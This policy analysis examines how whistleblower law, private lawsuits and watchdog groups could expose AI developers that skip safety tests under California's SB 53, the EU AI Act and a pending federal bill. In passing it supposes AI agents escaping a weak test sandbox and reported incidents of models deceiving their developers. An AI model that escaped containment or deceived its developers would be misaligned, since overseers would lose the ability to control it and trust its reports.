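It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could include everyone who works on information security, since a thief who stole a model might cause a critical safety incident. A court could also limit coverage to the safety team, or part of it. An engineer therefore may not know which protection she has until she has spoken up and lost her job.

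The danger also has to reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Few engineers could tell whether a weakness they had found might cause enough harm to meet SB 53's threshold.

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators narrowed the protections in early September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing contractors among the changes legislators made to address opposition to the bill.

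This gap is serious because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and developers frequently hire them to test models. A contractor who reports that a developer cancelled her test has no protection under SB 53. If she worked full-time for one company on a long contract, she might persuade a court that she was really an employee, but relying on that would be a considerable risk.

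### What happens after an employee reports

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report problems internally and anonymously. The developer must send the employee monthly updates and inform its directors and officers each quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This can get a warning past a manager who wants to ignore it. But employees who use the channel in good faith are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their suspicion. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

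Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This rule helps employees because a company can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and she disputes the reason it gave.

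Lawyers disagree about what damages an employee who wins a retaliation case could receive. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages among the remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory damages and predicts long, expensive cases. The state can also fine an employer for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

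California's Attorney General may also take no action on a protected report because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, he has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The public will learn little about how he handles reports, because these are exempt from the state's public records law. He must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports he has reviewed, but only from January 2027.

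### The EU's channel and the federal bill

The AI Office opened its own channel for insiders on 24 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*). People with a professional connection to a developer can use it, including contractors and shareholders (full list in Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Follow-up questions are valuable because an anonymous tip often leaves out the detail an investigator needs most. The Commission's page does not include the number of reports received.

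EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the tool's first eight months, insiders who used it had to rely mainly on anonymity. An engineer in San Francisco may find the new protection hard to use if her American employer fires her under an American contract.

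U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps in California's SB 53. It would cover contractors and former employees, and it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the government in June 2026 that agents could escape from the company's cyber test. Under the federal bill, she would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was substantial and specific. Under SB 53, she would have had to connect the weak sandbox to a catastrophic risk as defined in that law, unless the sandbox's weakness also broke the law.

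Under the bill, an employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and in late September 2026 tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November and does not include cash rewards. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the protections again.

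### Suing on the public's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* action, and keep part of the proceeds. The government therefore does not need to find the fraud or have a lawyer free to start the case. These suits led to more than $9 billion in recoveries from 1996 through 2005, according to *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College that compared companies covered by state versions of the law with other companies and found that such whistleblower incentives can also help deter fraud.

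Citizen suits under American environmental law offer plaintiffs no bounty. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue a factory that exceeds its permit, after giving the factory and the authorities 60 days' notice. Any penalty goes to the government, but the court can order the factory to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs if they win. Plaintiffs can often prove their case from the factory's own records, because factories must measure their discharges and file public reports of the results.

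The main objection to rewarding private plaintiffs is that they will choose cases by the size of the reward instead of the danger to the public. Suppose a lawyer must choose between two cases against an AI developer. In one, the company overcharged a government agency by $200 million, and the client's share would be at least $30 million. In the other, the company skipped a required test for biological weapons, and the client would get at most $300,000 from a $1 million penalty. The second case might matter far more to the public, but expert witnesses alone could cost more than the reward. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a fixed reward for proving that a developer skipped a required test.

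Companies also complain that rewards undermine their own compliance systems. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, would limit claimants who had not first reported internally to 10% of the recovery. An internal report can get a problem fixed faster than a lawsuit, and an engineer hoping for a large reward might wait for her company to skip a test instead of objecting beforehand. But reporting internally warns managers that someone has evidence against them.

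SB 53 allows neither kind of private suit, since only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The news site CalMatters reported that New York planned to rewrite its law largely to match California's, so the New York law is unlikely to make private suits much easier. The False Claims Act might apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency after falsely claiming to have tested it, but that case would be about defrauding a customer.

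People injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary law, and a House Democrat has proposed making this easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a lawsuit could force a developer to hand over internal records that no watchdog group could obtain, but it requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed.

### What watchdog groups can see

Watchdog groups can accuse a company without having been harmed by it or working there. They spend staff time and risk embarrassment if they misread a document, but unlike employees who report their employer, they do not risk losing their salaries. The Midas Project based its accusations against OpenAI on a comparison of published promises with published results. Other researchers compare companies with each other. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group found that only three of 13 companies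 regularly carried out incident reports and that its transparency scores had fallen on average over the previous year. A low score does not prove a breach, but it can help a regulator decide where to ask questions.

In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were following their own commitments. This is overstated, since the Midas Project found apparent gaps without inside access, but it is much closer to the truth for incidents and for models that companies use only internally.

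SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it will respond to critical safety incidents. To check whether a developer followed its framework, a watchdog would need to know what happened and how the company responded. The developer's report to the state might include both, but the report is exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summary will not name developers. If the summary lists two incidents in which models deceived their developers, nobody outside government will be able to match those incidents to the companies' frameworks.

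The Animal Law Foundation sent freedom of information requests to local councils and learned how rarely British farms are inspected. A similar group in California could still ask how many people at the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and how long they take, because the exemption covers only the reports themselves. The answers might show whether anyone was checking the reports.

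### A skipped test that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody has yet misused it. Under SB 53, the options open to employees and outsiders depend on what the developer promised and what it published.

| What the developer did | Employees | Private plaintiffs | Watchdog groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised the test, then left it out of its report | Any employee can report a violation | Cannot sue | Can notice the gap |
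| Promised the test, then falsely reported running it | Any employee can report a violation | Cannot sue | Probably cannot tell |
| Never promised the test | Only covered employees can report, and only a catastrophic danger | Cannot sue | Can criticise the framework but cannot show a breach |

Employees are the best hope in the first two cases, and in the second they may be the only one. But few people may know about the false report. In the survey of shop and food workers, 1.4% of those who had experienced a violation told a government agency. If ten employees knew about the skipped test and each had a 1.4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 13% (1 − 0.986^10). If only two knew, it would be about 3%.

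AI researchers might report more often because they worry about the risks, or less often because they have more money to lose. Each may also stay silent, expecting a colleague to report.

Even these low probabilities could deter a developer if the fine were large enough. In the earlier example, skipping the test saved $20 million. If every report led to the maximum EU fine of $1.2 billion, a 3% chance of a report would cost the developer about $36 million on average. Under SB 53, a 13% chance of a $1 million penalty would cost it only about $130,000.

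Watchdog groups can make employees more likely to report. An engineer may know that her team dropped a test but not that her company's framework promised to run it. This is the naming problem that keeps many injured people from complaining. If a watchdog publicly asks why the test is missing, she may realise that the company has broken the law and that she can report it. She can then tell the Attorney General which records to demand.
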